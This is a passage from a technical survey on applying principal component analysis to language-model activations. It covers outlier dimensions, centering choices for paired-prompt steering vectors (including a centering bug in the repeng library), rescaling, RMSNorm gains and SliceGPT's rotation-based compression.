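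Timkey and van Schijndel similarly found that outlier dimensions take distinctive values on periods and on the first token, so part of what they measured may be massive activations. But periods alone are frequent enough to make the first component depend on the choice of text. Suppose a coordinate differs by 20 between periods and all other tokens and is otherwise constant. Its variance is f(1 − f)·20², where f is the fraction of tokens that are periods. This is 19 for a text with 5% periods and 36 for one with 10%. If the strongest other direction has a variance of 25 in both texts, the coordinate is the second component at 5% periods and the first at 10%.

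In larger, more recent models, outlier dimensions seem to help predict common words. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model predict the next token after each of 50,000 passages of 100 words. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median activation was among the top 1% of absolute values in the layer. Pythia-12b had 36 such coordinates out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% but raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When all the other coordinates were set to zero instead, it predicted only 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

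Outlier dimensions raise the scores of common tokens because the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into predictions tends to have large entries for those tokens in these dimensions. The other dimensions can outweigh this effect when a rarer word fits the context better.

Not every model fits the pattern. OPT-13b had the most extreme outlier dimensions of the eight, on average 29 standard deviations above the mean, yet zeroing them lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Gemma-9b lost 0.4 points. The results also conflict directly with those for BERT, which predicted more common tokens when Puccetti and colleagues removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the conflict. BERT fills in masked words, whereas all eight of their models predict the next token.

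Outlier dimensions can also carry information about a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks. They then classified each input using only the highest-variance coordinate, according to whether it was above or below a threshold. GPT-2's average score fell only from 81.9 to 79.7, and ALBERT's from 85.4 to 80.1. RoBERTa's fell from 88.2 to 71.2, so the finding does not hold for every model. Fine-tuning also trains a model to separate the two answers, so the experiment does not show how much of this information was in the coordinate beforehand.

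How a paper defines an outlier dimension affects how its results apply to PCA. Macocco and colleagues' criterion can select a coordinate that is large but nearly constant, and centering would reduce that coordinate to nearly zero. Rudman and colleagues require a variance at least five times the average, which centering doesn't change. However, in a model with 4,096 coordinates, five times the average is 0.12% of the total variance, so a coordinate at that threshold may have no visible effect on the leading components.

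### Cleaning the data or deleting signal

The best evidence for treating outlier dimensions as a nuisance comes from similarity judgments. When Timkey and van Schijndel put all coordinates on the same scale, cosine similarity agreed better with human ratings of word pairs in nearly every layer of the four models. They also found that, in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity, one at a time, barely changed the models' predictions.

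Parupudi obtained a similar result by removing principal components instead of coordinates. On the nine encoders with a dominant coordinate, removing the top ten components raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and the reference scores from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had little effect, so the gain did not come simply from having fewer dimensions.

On the ten other encoders, removing the top ten components lowered the correlation by 0.014, because their leading directions contained useful information. In BERT, removing outlier dimensions does far more damage. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed coordinates 308 and 381 throughout a fine-tuned BERT, and its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 84.5%. Macocco and colleagues also measured substantial losses,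 of 5 to 18 percentage points, in Pythia-12b and four similar models. They zeroed up to 38 coordinates at once, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one at a time in much smaller models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Setting a coordinate to zero can damage the model even if the coordinate stores little information. Transformers rescale each activation by its size, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* points out that an outlier dimension dominates this size. If a coordinate accounts for 90% of an activation's squared length, setting it to zero makes every other coordinate about three times as large after rescaling. Accuracy may then fall because those other values are wrong.

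An analyst can avoid harming the model by running it unchanged and removing the coordinate only from the recorded activations. The components then describe how the remaining coordinates vary, and the analysis loses any information that was only in the removed one.

A direction's variance does not show how much the model depends on it. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that every model it covers, up to Qwen2.5-7B, needs 70–90% of its width to keep its behavior within 5% of normal, even though a few directions hold much of the variance. Many low-variance directions are therefore evidently necessary, while very large coordinates can be nearly irrelevant, as in OPT-13b. Finding out whether a particular outlier dimension matters for a particular behavior requires intervening on it in that model.

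Removing outlier dimensions seems better for finding patterns shared by many coordinates, since a single outlier coordinate can otherwise take up a whole component. In a study of word frequency or of a fine-tuned classifier, however, removal could delete the information the researcher is looking for.

### Current models and the limits of clipping

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variance outlier dimensions hold in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 2,048 centered token activations from the last layer. On average, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the total variance (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19% (4% to 31%).

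In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a coordinate with 9% of the total variance has nearly 370 times the variance of an average coordinate. It is likely to dominate the first component unless another direction holds more than 9%. If it held only 1%, many shared directions could have more variance. When one component holds much more than 9%, massive activations are a more likely cause. This happens in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M, where *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a first component with over 90% of the variance.

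Chakraborty and colleagues then clipped the five highest-variance coordinates, replacing any value more than three standard deviations from the mean with the value at that limit. The ranking of the eight models by participation ratio and by effective rank did not change. This is good evidence that outliers do not distort such rankings, but the comparison covers only eigenvalues, which can stay the same even when the components turn by a large angle.

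Clipping can also leave an outlier dimension almost unchanged. If the coordinate is normally distributed, only 0.27% of its values are more than three standard deviations from the mean, and clipping them reduces the variance by 0.5%. The coordinate with variance 100 in the earlier example would have variance 99.5 after clipping and would still be the first component.

Clipping works much better on rare extreme values than on wide variation across ordinary tokens. Suppose a coordinate is 100 on one token in 512 and has mean 0 and variance 1 on the others. Its variance is about 20.5. Clipping at three standard deviations replaces the 100 with about 13.8 and lowers the variance to 1.4. If clipping changes the first component drastically, a few extreme tokens were probably responsible. If removing the coordinate changes the component but clipping doesn't, the coordinate varies widely across ordinary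 tokens.

### Checking an analysis

To check for outlier dimensions, the analyst should first remove massive activations, then compute each coordinate's mean and variance and sort the coordinates by variance. The analyst has to do this separately for each layer because, in the models that Macocco and colleagues studied, most outlier dimensions in the last layer were not outliers in earlier layers.

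The next check is on the entries of each leading component. Their squares sum to 1, so the largest square is the share of the component's weight on one coordinate. In a random direction with 4,096 coordinates, the largest square is only about 0.004. A value of 0.9 means the component is practically a single coordinate, and even 0.3 is worth investigating. The check should cover roughly the first ten components, because a strong shared direction may have moved the outlier dimension to a lower rank.

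A list of each coordinate's variance can miss a high-variance direction that is spread over many coordinates. A direction with variance 100 that weights 1,000 coordinates equally adds only 0.1 to the variance of each, so no coordinate stands out. PCA will still find this direction, and removing a few coordinates will hardly affect it.

The next step is to recompute the components twice, once after clipping the suspicious coordinates and once after setting them to zero. Zeroing has the same effect as deletion but keeps the same number of coordinates, so the vectors are easier to compare. If the outlier dimension was uncorrelated with the others, zeroing it removes one component and moves the later ones up a place. If the removed component was the first, the old second component should be compared with the new first one, because comparing the two first components would give a cosine near zero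 and wrongly suggest that everything had changed. If the outlier dimension was correlated with the others, the later components may also change direction.

Deleting the first principal component differs from deleting an outlier dimension because it also removes what the other coordinates contributed to that component. It can also be hard to decide how many components to delete. Timkey and van Schijndel found that deleting only the first worked better than deleting seven in RoBERTa's last layer, while in GPT-2's last layer, no number gave a significant improvement.

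Before discarding an outlier dimension, it is useful to plot its values against token frequency and position, with periods marked separately. In a fine-tuned model, it is also useful to compare its values across the classes. A clear pattern gives the component a meaning, even if it only indicates that a token is common.

Publishing results with and without rescaling each coordinate lets readers see how much the results depend on the outlier coordinates. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) reports both for measurements of part of speech in three small language models, and the differences are slight. In the 125-million-parameter model, for example, the estimated effect of word class is 0.072 with rescaling and 0.074 without. If the two versions of a PCA disagree, a description of the first component without rescaling should name the coordinate responsible and give its share of the weight.

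## Choosing whether and how to center

If an analyst doesn't subtract the mean, a large, constant coordinate can dominate the first component, even though it doesn't explain how activations differ. But subtracting the mean can also be a mistake when researchers run PCA on the differences between paired prompts, because the mean difference is often what they want to find.

### How the mean becomes a component

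PCA functions generally center the data, but an SVD of the raw activations does not. In *What is the difference between PCA solutions?*, a forum question, Wenlong (2012) compared the components from two analyses. The first three were each about 160 degrees from their counterparts (20 degrees after a sign flip), and the low-variance components were perpendicular to theirs. Peter Perkins replied that MATLAB's PCA function centers the data first, while someone who calls the SVD directly may not have centered it.

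An SVD of the raw matrix X finds the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix C = XᵀX / n instead of those of Σ. Let μ be the mean activation and write each activation as xᵢ = μ + x̃ᵢ. Then

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (μ + x̃ᵢ)(μ + x̃ᵢ)ᵀ = μμᵀ + Σ,

because the x̃ᵢ average to zero and the cross terms vanish. For any unit vector v, this gives vᵀCv = vᵀΣv + (v·μ)². The first uncentered component therefore maximizes the variance plus the squared length of the mean along v.

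Suppose the covariance matrix Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the mean is (0, m). Then the uncentered second-moment matrix C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1 + m². The first uncentered component is the first axis when m² is below 3 and the second axis when m² is above 3. With m = 10, the second axis accounts for 96% of the average squared length but only 20% of the variance. The first centered component is the first axis for every m.

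At m² = 3, the two eigenvalues of C are equal, and a tiny change in the mean can rotate the components. If the mean is (0.1, √3) instead of (0, √3), the first uncentered component is about 44 degrees from the first axis. The eigenvalues of Σ are still 4 and 1, so the centered components don't change.

In higher dimensions, a long mean forces the first uncentered component to point nearly along it. Let φ be the angle between the two and λ₁ the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The first uncentered component must score at least as high on vᵀCv as the direction of the mean, which scores at least ‖μ‖². Its own score is at most λ₁ + ‖μ‖² cos²φ. Combining the two gives

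sin²φ ≤ λ₁/‖μ‖².

If the squared length of the mean is 100 times the largest variance, the angle is at most 5.7 degrees.

Uncentered components are suitable for some purposes. The first k of them span the best k-dimensional subspace through the origin for reconstructing the raw activations. A weight matrix in the model also multiplies the whole activation, not its deviation from the mean, which is one reason to use an uncentered matrix in methods like ROME. The choice makes a large difference only to someone who interprets the individual components. For compression, it changes the number of dimensions needed by at most one, because k centered components plus a stored mean reconstruct the data at least as well as k uncentered components, and k + 1 uncentered components do at least as well as either.

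### The size of the mean in real models

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the mean with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where ‖σ‖² is the total variance, summed over all coordinates. The mean accounts for a share γ²/(1 + γ²) of the average squared length. They computed γ for 454 combinations of model and layer to explain why many directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary never activate. In these networks, a large mean typically comes from outlier dimensions with nearly constant values. The ratio predicted the share of inactive directions before training, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two ways in which a direction can be inactive.

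γ was largest in the biology models, at about 15 in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and about 8 in layer 24 of the protein model ESM3. The mean made up over 98% of the average squared length in both. In GPT-2, γ was below 1. Only 87 of the 454 combinations are layers of text models, and these come from five models (GPT-2, two Pythia models and two ModernBERT models). The overall range is therefore weak evidence about current large language models.

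Even a γ below 1 can change the first component if the data isn't centered. Suppose the mean is perpendicular to the first centered component and the variance along the mean is negligible. The first uncentered component then points along the mean when γ² exceeds the first centered component's share of the total variance. If that share is 10%, the threshold is γ of about 0.32.

The published γ values are also higher than those an analyst would get from raw activations. Simon and colleagues normalized each token's activation before computing γ, because tokens with large norms increase the standard deviation more than the mean. Normalizing raised γ by a median factor of 2.5 across GPT-2's layers and 4.3 across ModernBERT-Large's, so a normalized value of 0.8 in GPT-2 might correspond to a raw value of 0.32. Filtering out massive activations could also raise γ, since they are one source of very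 large norms. It is safest to compute γ on the same activations used for the PCA.

The mean should also come from those same activations. If an analyst subtracts some other vector c, the second-moment matrix becomes Σ + (μ − c)(μ − c)ᵀ, so any error in the center adds apparent variance along the direction of that error. In the earlier example of 512-token texts, the first token's activation has norm 1,000, while the others have norm 1 and average to zero. The mean over all tokens has a length of about 1.95. If the analyst subtracts this mean, drops the first tokens and runs an SVD without centering again, the leftover offset adds about 3.8 to the average squared length, nearly four times the total variance of the ordinary activations. Computing the mean after filtering avoids this.

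Simon and colleagues usually centered on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because it worked better than the mean for some models. A few extreme tokens shift the median far less than the mean. For PCA, however, only centering on the mean gives the covariance matrix, because any difference between the median and the mean adds another term. Centering also doesn't spread out variance that is concentrated in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, for example, four of 4,096 principal components capture 99% of the variance.

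### All-but-the-Top

Some researchers remove the leading components along with the mean. Mu and Viswanath (2017) developed this method in *All-but-the-Top* for word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In the five sets of English vectors they describe, the length of the mean vector was 25% to 54% of the average vector length. Subtracting the mean still left much of the variation in a few directions.

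"All-but-the-Top" first subtracts the mean over the whole vocabulary from each word vector. It then runs PCA on the centered vectors and removes their projection onto the first D components, where D is roughly the number of dimensions divided by 100. The main experiments used 300-dimensional vectors, with D = 3 for word2vec and D = 2 for GloVe.

The published formula subtracts the projection of the original vector instead of the centered one. If P is the projection onto the D removed components, every processed vector therefore keeps the same offset, −Pμ, in the subspace that the method was supposed to clear. This offset has no effect on a later centered PCA, but it changes cosine similarities. Projecting the centered vector avoids the offset.

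The method improved most of Mu and Viswanath's results. The correlation between cosine similarity and human similarity ratings rose by an average of about 1.7 points across seven sets of ratings, and results on 21 tests of sentence similarity improved by an average of 4%. With GloVe vectors, the correlation rose from 46.41 to 52.04 on a set of rare words but fell from 76.96 to 74.36 on RG65, a small set of word pairs. These tests compare the original vectors with the result of both steps, so they don't show how much of the gain came from centering.

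Centering subtracts the same vector from every word, so it preserves all differences between words, whereas removing a component deletes every difference along it. Mu and Viswanath found that the first two components largely reflect word frequency, which is a nuisance for judging meaning but useful in a study of frequency. Whether removal helps therefore depends on what the leading components contain, as with Parupudi's sentence encoders.

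*Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same two steps to 768-dimensional representations from pretrained language models, after reducing each word's occurrences to a single vector. The mean is then taken over the vocabulary, so "the" counts once, whereas in a mean over running text it counts every time it occurs. If common words have unusual activations, the two means can be far apart.

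### Differences between paired prompts

To find a direction for a behavior such as refusal, researchers often collect pairs of examples that differ mainly in that behavior. Let hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ be the activations of the two examples in pair i, and let δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. Researchers can estimate the direction with the mean difference δ̄ or with the first principal component of the δᵢ.

Centered PCA subtracts the mean difference δ̄ before finding a direction. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) illustrate the problem with an idealized case where every difference equals a vector v*. The mean difference recovers v* exactly. The centered differences are all zero, so all the eigenvalues are zero, the first component is undefined, and any vector a program returns is arbitrary.

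Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the best single shift from negative to positive examples in terms of squared error. The average squared error of a vector v splits into two parts:

average of ‖δᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖δᵢ − δ̄‖² + ‖δ̄ − v‖².

Only the second part depends on v, and it is zero when v = δ̄. This result concerns distances between activations, so experiments are needed to determine whether δ̄ is also the best vector for changing the model's behavior.

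A test on Llama-7B-Chat compared the mean of the activation differences with their first principal component by adding each vector to the activations at layer 13 and measuring how often the model chose the answer that matched the target behavior. The mean difference did better on all seven behaviors. For refusal, accuracy was 90% with the mean difference and 64% with the first component. For self-awareness, it was 80% and 32%. The gaps were smallest, at 6 points, for survival instinct and wealth seeking.

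Some of this gap may come from the vectors' lengths rather than their directions. Im and Li scaled each principal component to length 1 but left the mean difference at its natural length, then chose multipliers for both from the same range of 0.5 to 3. If the natural length was much greater than 1, the components were probably too short to have much effect on the model. Their plot of the activations for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) is better evidence about direction, because it shows that the positive and negative examples differed along a line almost perpendicular to the PCA vector.

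There are two simple ways to run PCA on paired data without losing the mean difference. The first is to flip the sign of each δᵢ at random. The flipped differences then average to about zero, so centering removes almost nothing. Flipping doesn't change δᵢδᵢᵀ, since the two minus signs cancel, and the covariance matrix is therefore close to

(1/n) Σᵢ δᵢδᵢᵀ = Σ_δ + δ̄δ̄ᵀ,

where Σ_δ is the covariance matrix of the original differences. In Im and Li's idealized case, chance imbalances in the signs remove on average 1/n of the variance along v*, which is 1% for 100 pairs. Including both δᵢ and −δᵢ for every pair removes the imbalance altogether.

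The second way is to center each pair on its midpoint, (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻)/2. The two activations become δᵢ/2 and −δᵢ/2, which average to zero. Their covariance matrix is one quarter of Σ_δ + δ̄δ̄ᵀ, so it has the same components. Midpoint centering also removes what the two prompts have in common, such as their topic. Subtracting one global mean from all the activations would leave differences in topic between pairs, and these could easily dominate the first component.

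Neither method guarantees that the first component will be the mean difference. For example, if Σ_δ = diag(4, 1) and the mean difference is (0, 1.5), with squared length 2.25, the first component is still the first axis. Neither method determines the component's sign either, so the analyst has to orient it afterwards, for example by making its dot product with δ̄ positive. If the goal is the mean difference, computing it directly is simpler and more reliable. The Python library steering-vectors does this by default.

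Centering can also leave part of the concept in place. Suppose the difference for pair i is δᵢ = aᵢc, where c is the concept direction and aᵢ is the strength of the contrast. Centering removes the average strength, but c is still the first component as long as the strength varies. Real differences also vary in other ways, and this variation may be larger than the variation in aᵢ, in which case c may not be the first component.

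*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the mean difference δ̄ lies in the leading centered components. The method corrects behaviors such as unnecessary tool calls by rescaling the part of an activation that lies in a small subspace. That subspace comes from centered PCA on paired differences between activations taken after the model's final normalization. If the columns of V are the first r components, they capture a share ‖Vᵀδ̄‖²/‖δ̄‖² of the mean difference's squared length. The table gives this share for the paper's tool-use task, and the angle between the mean difference and the subspace at r = 8.

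| Model | r = 4 | r = 8 | Angle at r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.4% | 43.0% | 49° |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 62.1% | 38° |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 67.0% | 79.6% | 27° |

These shares are far above chance, since eight random directions among 3,072 (the width of the Llama model) would capture only about 0.26%. Still, the Llama subspace misses more than half of the mean difference. He and colleagues built an alternative for this model that uses the mean difference as the first direction and the leading components of the remaining variation as the other seven. Accuracy on tool decisions rose from 65.6% to 66.8%, and the share of necessary tool calls that the model kept rose from 94.0% to 97.5%. These gains are small and come from one model on one task, so they are weak evidence that the missing part matters for behavior in general.

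He and colleagues had a good reason to center, because the mean difference contains everything that consistently distinguishes the two sets of examples, including tone and format. If every positive example is longer than its partner, length becomes part of δ̄. Centering removes both this nuisance and the concept, and no choice of center can separate them. Separating them requires better pairs, such as ones matched for length and format.

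### When every pair has the same positive prompt

A particularly bad case occurs when every pair uses the same positive prompt. *Two bugs in repeng* describes this case in repeng, a Python library for building steering vectors, and its author also reported it as GitHub issue 77. The aim was to find a direction for oceans, so the positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans.", while the negative prompts covered a list of unrelated words.

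Let h⁺ be the activation for the fixed prompt and h̄⁻ the mean of the negative activations. The centered differences are

δᵢ − δ̄ = (h⁺ − hᵢ⁻) − (h⁺ − h̄⁻) = −(hᵢ⁻ − h̄⁻).

The ocean prompt cancels completely, so the differences have exactly the same covariance matrix as the negative activations. Replacing oceans with any other topic would give the same components. In the test, repeng's vector had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first component of the negative activations at every layer.

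The split-half agreement of this vector was only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference, so a careful user might have noticed a problem. But a larger and more varied list of negative words could have produced a highly reproducible first component that still had nothing to do with oceans. A more direct test is to change the positive prompt and see whether the vector changes.

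The fault affects only pairs with a constant prompt on one side, and it is separate from the unseeded solver that *Two bugs in repeng* also describes. Using the mean difference fixes it. Centering on pair midpoints puts δ̄ back into the matrix, although the variation among the negative prompts could still be larger than δ̄. IBM's *Activation Steering* library also had a PCA centering bug, with a fix listed in July 2025, and it recommends a pairwise option to get closer to the results in its accompanying paper.

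### Which mean to subtract

Activations often fall into groups, such as positions, classes or datasets, and an analyst can subtract a separate mean from each group instead of one global mean. If group g contains a fraction p_g of the activations and has mean μ_g, the covariance matrix splits into

Σ = Σ_within + Σ_g p_g (μ_g − μ)(μ_g − μ)ᵀ.

The first term is the average of the within-group covariance matrices, weighted by group size, and the sum over g is the variation between the group means. Subtracting each group's mean from its members removes that sum, so the choice of mean determines which differences the components can describe.

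| Mean subtracted | Question the components answer |
|---|---|
| None | Which directions hold most of the activations' squared length? |
| Global | How do activations differ from the average activation? |
| Per position | How do activations at the same position differ between texts? |
| Per class | What varies among examples with the same label? |
| Per dataset | What varies within datasets, apart from differences between their averages? |

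Subtracting per-position means is useful when variation due to position is unwanted. A BOS token has the same activation in every text, so subtracting its mean sets it to zero. If the first token is an ordinary one, its massive activation varies slightly between texts. If the norm is 1,000 and varies by 1%, deviations of about 10 remain, and in 512-token texts they add about 0.2 to the total variance. That could still be comparable to the variance along the leading direction of the ordinary activations. Massive activations on delimiters may remain almost unchanged, because delimiters occur at different positions in different texts. Filtering is therefore still necessary. Each position also needs a reasonable number of texts, since with only one text every activation equals its position's mean.

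Subtracting each class's mean removes the average difference between the classes, so it is a poor choice for finding a class direction but useful when the label is a nuisance. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* describes a case where researchers attach both "label: positive" and "label: negative" to every text and look for a direction that separates the true label from the false one. They subtract one mean from all the activations with positive labels and another from all those with negative labels, which is meant to remove the effect of the label's wording. After this step, PCA on the differences between paired activations works almost as well as Contrast Consistent Search.

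This centering is equivalent to centering the differences, the same step that deletes the concept in ordinary steering pairs. It can work here because the positive label is true for some texts and false for others. Write δᵢ = w + tᵢc, where w is the effect of the wording, c is the direction for truth, and tᵢ is 1 if the positive label is true and −1 if it is false. Centering subtracts the mean, w + t̄c, which leaves a variance of (1 − t̄²)‖c‖² along c. All of ‖c‖² remains if the positive label is true for half the texts (t̄ = 0), 36% remains if it is true for 90% of them (t̄ = 0.8), and none remains if it is true for all of them. An analyst who centers paired differences therefore needs to know whether the concept points the same way in every pair.

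When several datasets are pooled, subtracting a global mean makes the components depend on the proportions of the datasets. Suppose the means of a code dataset and a prose dataset are 6 apart, and the largest variance within the datasets is 5, in a perpendicular direction. With equal amounts of code and prose, the difference between the means adds ½ · ½ · 36 = 9 to the variance along the line between them, and the first component separates code from prose. With 10% code, it adds only 0.1 · 0.9 · 36 = 3.24, so if there is little other variance along that line, the first component describes variation within the datasets instead. Subtracting each dataset's own mean removes the difference between their averages whatever the proportions, although the weighting of the datasets still affects Σ_within.

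Mu and Viswanath draw a related distinction between directions computed from one dataset and those computed from a whole vocabulary. They suggest that the top direction in a single dataset, such as a set of news headlines or tweets, may reflect what texts of that kind have in common. Removing that direction could help within one dataset, but it would make results hard to compare across datasets, because each would have lost a different direction.

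The choice of mean also matters when an analyst applies old components to new data. To measure how far the new activations have moved, the analyst should subtract the original mean before computing the scores. Subtracting the new data's own mean makes the average score zero on every component, which hides any overall shift. The analyst therefore needs to save the original mean with the components and record which tokens and texts went into it.

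## Choosing whether to rescale or whiten

Even after centering, rescaling individual activation dimensions can change the directions of the principal components. Analysts often rescale so that a few outlier dimensions don't dominate the leading components. But rescaling can also bring well-separated eigenvalues close together, and full whitening removes all the differences in variance that PCA uses to find components.

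### Why components depend on scale

Suppose we replace every activation x with Ax, where A is an invertible d × d matrix. The covariance matrix changes from Σ to AΣAᵀ. If A is orthogonal and v is a component with eigenvalue λ, then AᵀA = I and

AΣAᵀ(Av) = AΣv = λAv.

Rotating the activations rotates each principal component with them and leaves its eigenvalue unchanged. Multiplying all activations by the same number s is also harmless, because it multiplies every eigenvalue by s² and does not change the components.

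Other linear maps can make any orthonormal basis the principal components. Let W be a matrix whose columns are that basis, and let D be a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. If the activation covariance Σ is invertible, the map A = WD^(1/2)Σ^(−1/2) changes it to WDWᵀ, whose components are the columns of W.

PCA maximizes vᵀΣv over vectors with vᵀv = 1, a constraint that depends on how we measure length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that ranking directions by variance requires an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles. The mean difference δ̄ between paired prompts doesn't require one, since any linear map A changes δ̄ to Aδ̄.

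### Standardization can create a near-tie

Two coordinates with the covariance matrix [100, 3; 3, 1] have a correlation of 3/(10 · 1) = 0.3. The matrix has eigenvalues 100.09 and 0.91, and its first component lies 1.7 degrees from the first axis. Standardizing divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives the matrix [1, 0.3; 0.3, 1]. This matrix has eigenvalues 1.3 and 0.7, and its first component lies 45 degrees from that axis.

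The first component of two standardized coordinates lies at 45 degrees if their correlation is positive and at −45 degrees if it is negative, regardless of the correlation's size. If the correlation moves from +0.05 to −0.05, the standardized component turns by 90 degrees, while the first component of the raw data turns by only 0.6 degrees. The standardized component is less stable because its eigenvalues are nearly equal, at 1.05 and 0.95, while the raw eigenvalues stay near 100 and 1. With 400 independent activations and a true correlation of 0.05, about one sample in six would have a negative correlation and therefore give the perpendicular component.

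Standardizing can do the same in many dimensions. In the earlier example with 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1, standardizing turns the covariance matrix into the identity. Every direction then has the same variance, so the outlier dimension no longer determines the first principal component, and no other direction does either.

Standardizing the coordinates works far better when many of them share a pattern. If 1,000 standardized coordinates all have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 999 · 0.05 = 50.95 and all the others are 0.95. A first component supported by that many weak correlations is much more stable than one that depends on a single pair.

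*Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models* (Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues, 2019) found that dividing by estimated standard deviations often makes the leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors fluctuate less from sample to sample. The paper studied data in which a few population eigenvalues are well separated from the rest, and compared the sample correlation matrix with the sample covariance matrix of data whose true variances are all 1. The leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors had the same limits in both cases. Standardization can also increase the fluctuations. With two groups of identical variables and a correlation of −r between the groups, the second eigenvalue fluctuates more after standardization if r is above about 0.41.

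These results apply to independent samples and a fixed population correlation matrix. They show that estimating the standard deviations is rarely the problem, but rescaling still removes any eigenvalue gap that existed only because the coordinates had different variances.

### Where the activation is read

An analyst can also change the scale unintentionally by recording activations at a different point in the model. The options give weight to different things.

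| Activations used | What makes a direction's variance large |
|---|---|
| Raw residual stream | Large absolute values, including those of long activations |
| Standardized coordinates | Correlations shared by many coordinates |
| Each activation divided by its norm | Values that are large relative to the rest of the same activation |
| Output of a normalization layer | Relative values multiplied by the layer's learned gains |

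Dividing each activation by its norm scales each token differently, so it can reorder the components even when no coordinate is rescaled separately. Suppose 10% of tokens have activations at ±10 on the first axis and the other 90% have activations at ±2 on the second. The raw variances are 10 and 3.6, so the first axis is the first component. After normalization the variances are 0.1 and 0.9, so the second axis becomes the first component.

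Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides each activation vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If Σ is the covariance matrix before the gains and G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the covariance afterwards is GΣG. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, gains of 0.5 and 2 change the variances to 1 and 4, which moves the first principal component from the first coordinate to the second. Two analysts who record the same layer just before and just after the gains could therefore report perpendicular first components.

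The gains are also partly arbitrary. Doubling one gain and halving the weights that read the same coordinate in the next block leaves the model's output unchanged but quadruples that coordinate's variance after the gain. Some software folds all the gains into the next weight matrix. An analyst should therefore record whether the activations include the gains and whether the software has folded them into the weights.

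### What the model itself leaves unchanged

One way to judge a scale is to check whether it gives the same description for any two sets of weights that compute the same function. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that, once the gains are folded into the next weights, one can rotate the whole residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing the output. They call this property computational invariance. The weights that write to the stream absorb Q, and the weights that read from it absorb the inverse rotation. The normalization doesn't interfere, because rotating an activation doesn't change its length.

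Stretching individual coordinates changes the length of the activation vector. RMSNorm without gains maps (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), up to a constant factor. If we double the first coordinate, normalize, and then halve it again, we get (0.42, 0.55), which is 0.69 times the correct output. For (4, 3), the factor is 0.59. Because the error differs between tokens, no fixed change to the next weights can correct it.

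Rotating the residual stream leaves the network's function unchanged, and ordinary principal components rotate with it, but standardized components do not. For example, the covariance matrix [100, 3; 3, 1] has a standardized first component at 45 degrees. Rotating it by 1.7 degrees makes it diagonal, and standardizing the result gives the identity matrix, which has no distinct first component. Two copies of the same network with identical outputs could therefore differ in whether they have a standardized first component.

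This objection is serious if a standardized component is treated as a property of the function. It is less serious if the component is used to describe one trained model, since outlier dimensions do line up with the coordinate axes of the weights that training produced. Yao and colleagues accept such descriptions, but they argue that a researcher must show the geometry is stable across seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

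Older models with LayerNorm need an extra step because LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's own coordinates. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the preceding weights. In a model that applies LayerNorm before every block and before the output, variance along (1, 1, …, 1) has no effect on any prediction, so removing that direction before PCA is easy to justify.

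SliceGPT uses this freedom to compress models. It rotates the activations at each block onto their uncentered principal components and deletes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. Deleting 25% of the directions in Llama 2 70B raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.32 to 4.60. When Ashkboos and colleagues instead deleted the columns or rows with the smallest norms, without rotating first, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. They had to compute SliceGPT's eigenvectors in double precision because single precision affected the final accuracy.

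*Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) applied the method to two speech-recognition encoders. Rotating without deleting anything left the error rates unchanged. Deleting half the directions in one encoder raised its error rate at detecting a spoken keyword from 6.67% to 6.87%, while keeping a random half of the coordinates raised it to 50%, no better than guessing.

High-variance directions are thus collectively useful to these models. That supports using PCA to choose a subspace for compression, but it is little evidence about whether any single component has a meaning. Computational invariance rules out only measures that favor particular coordinates. Many others remain, so it doesn't prove that ordinary length is the right one.

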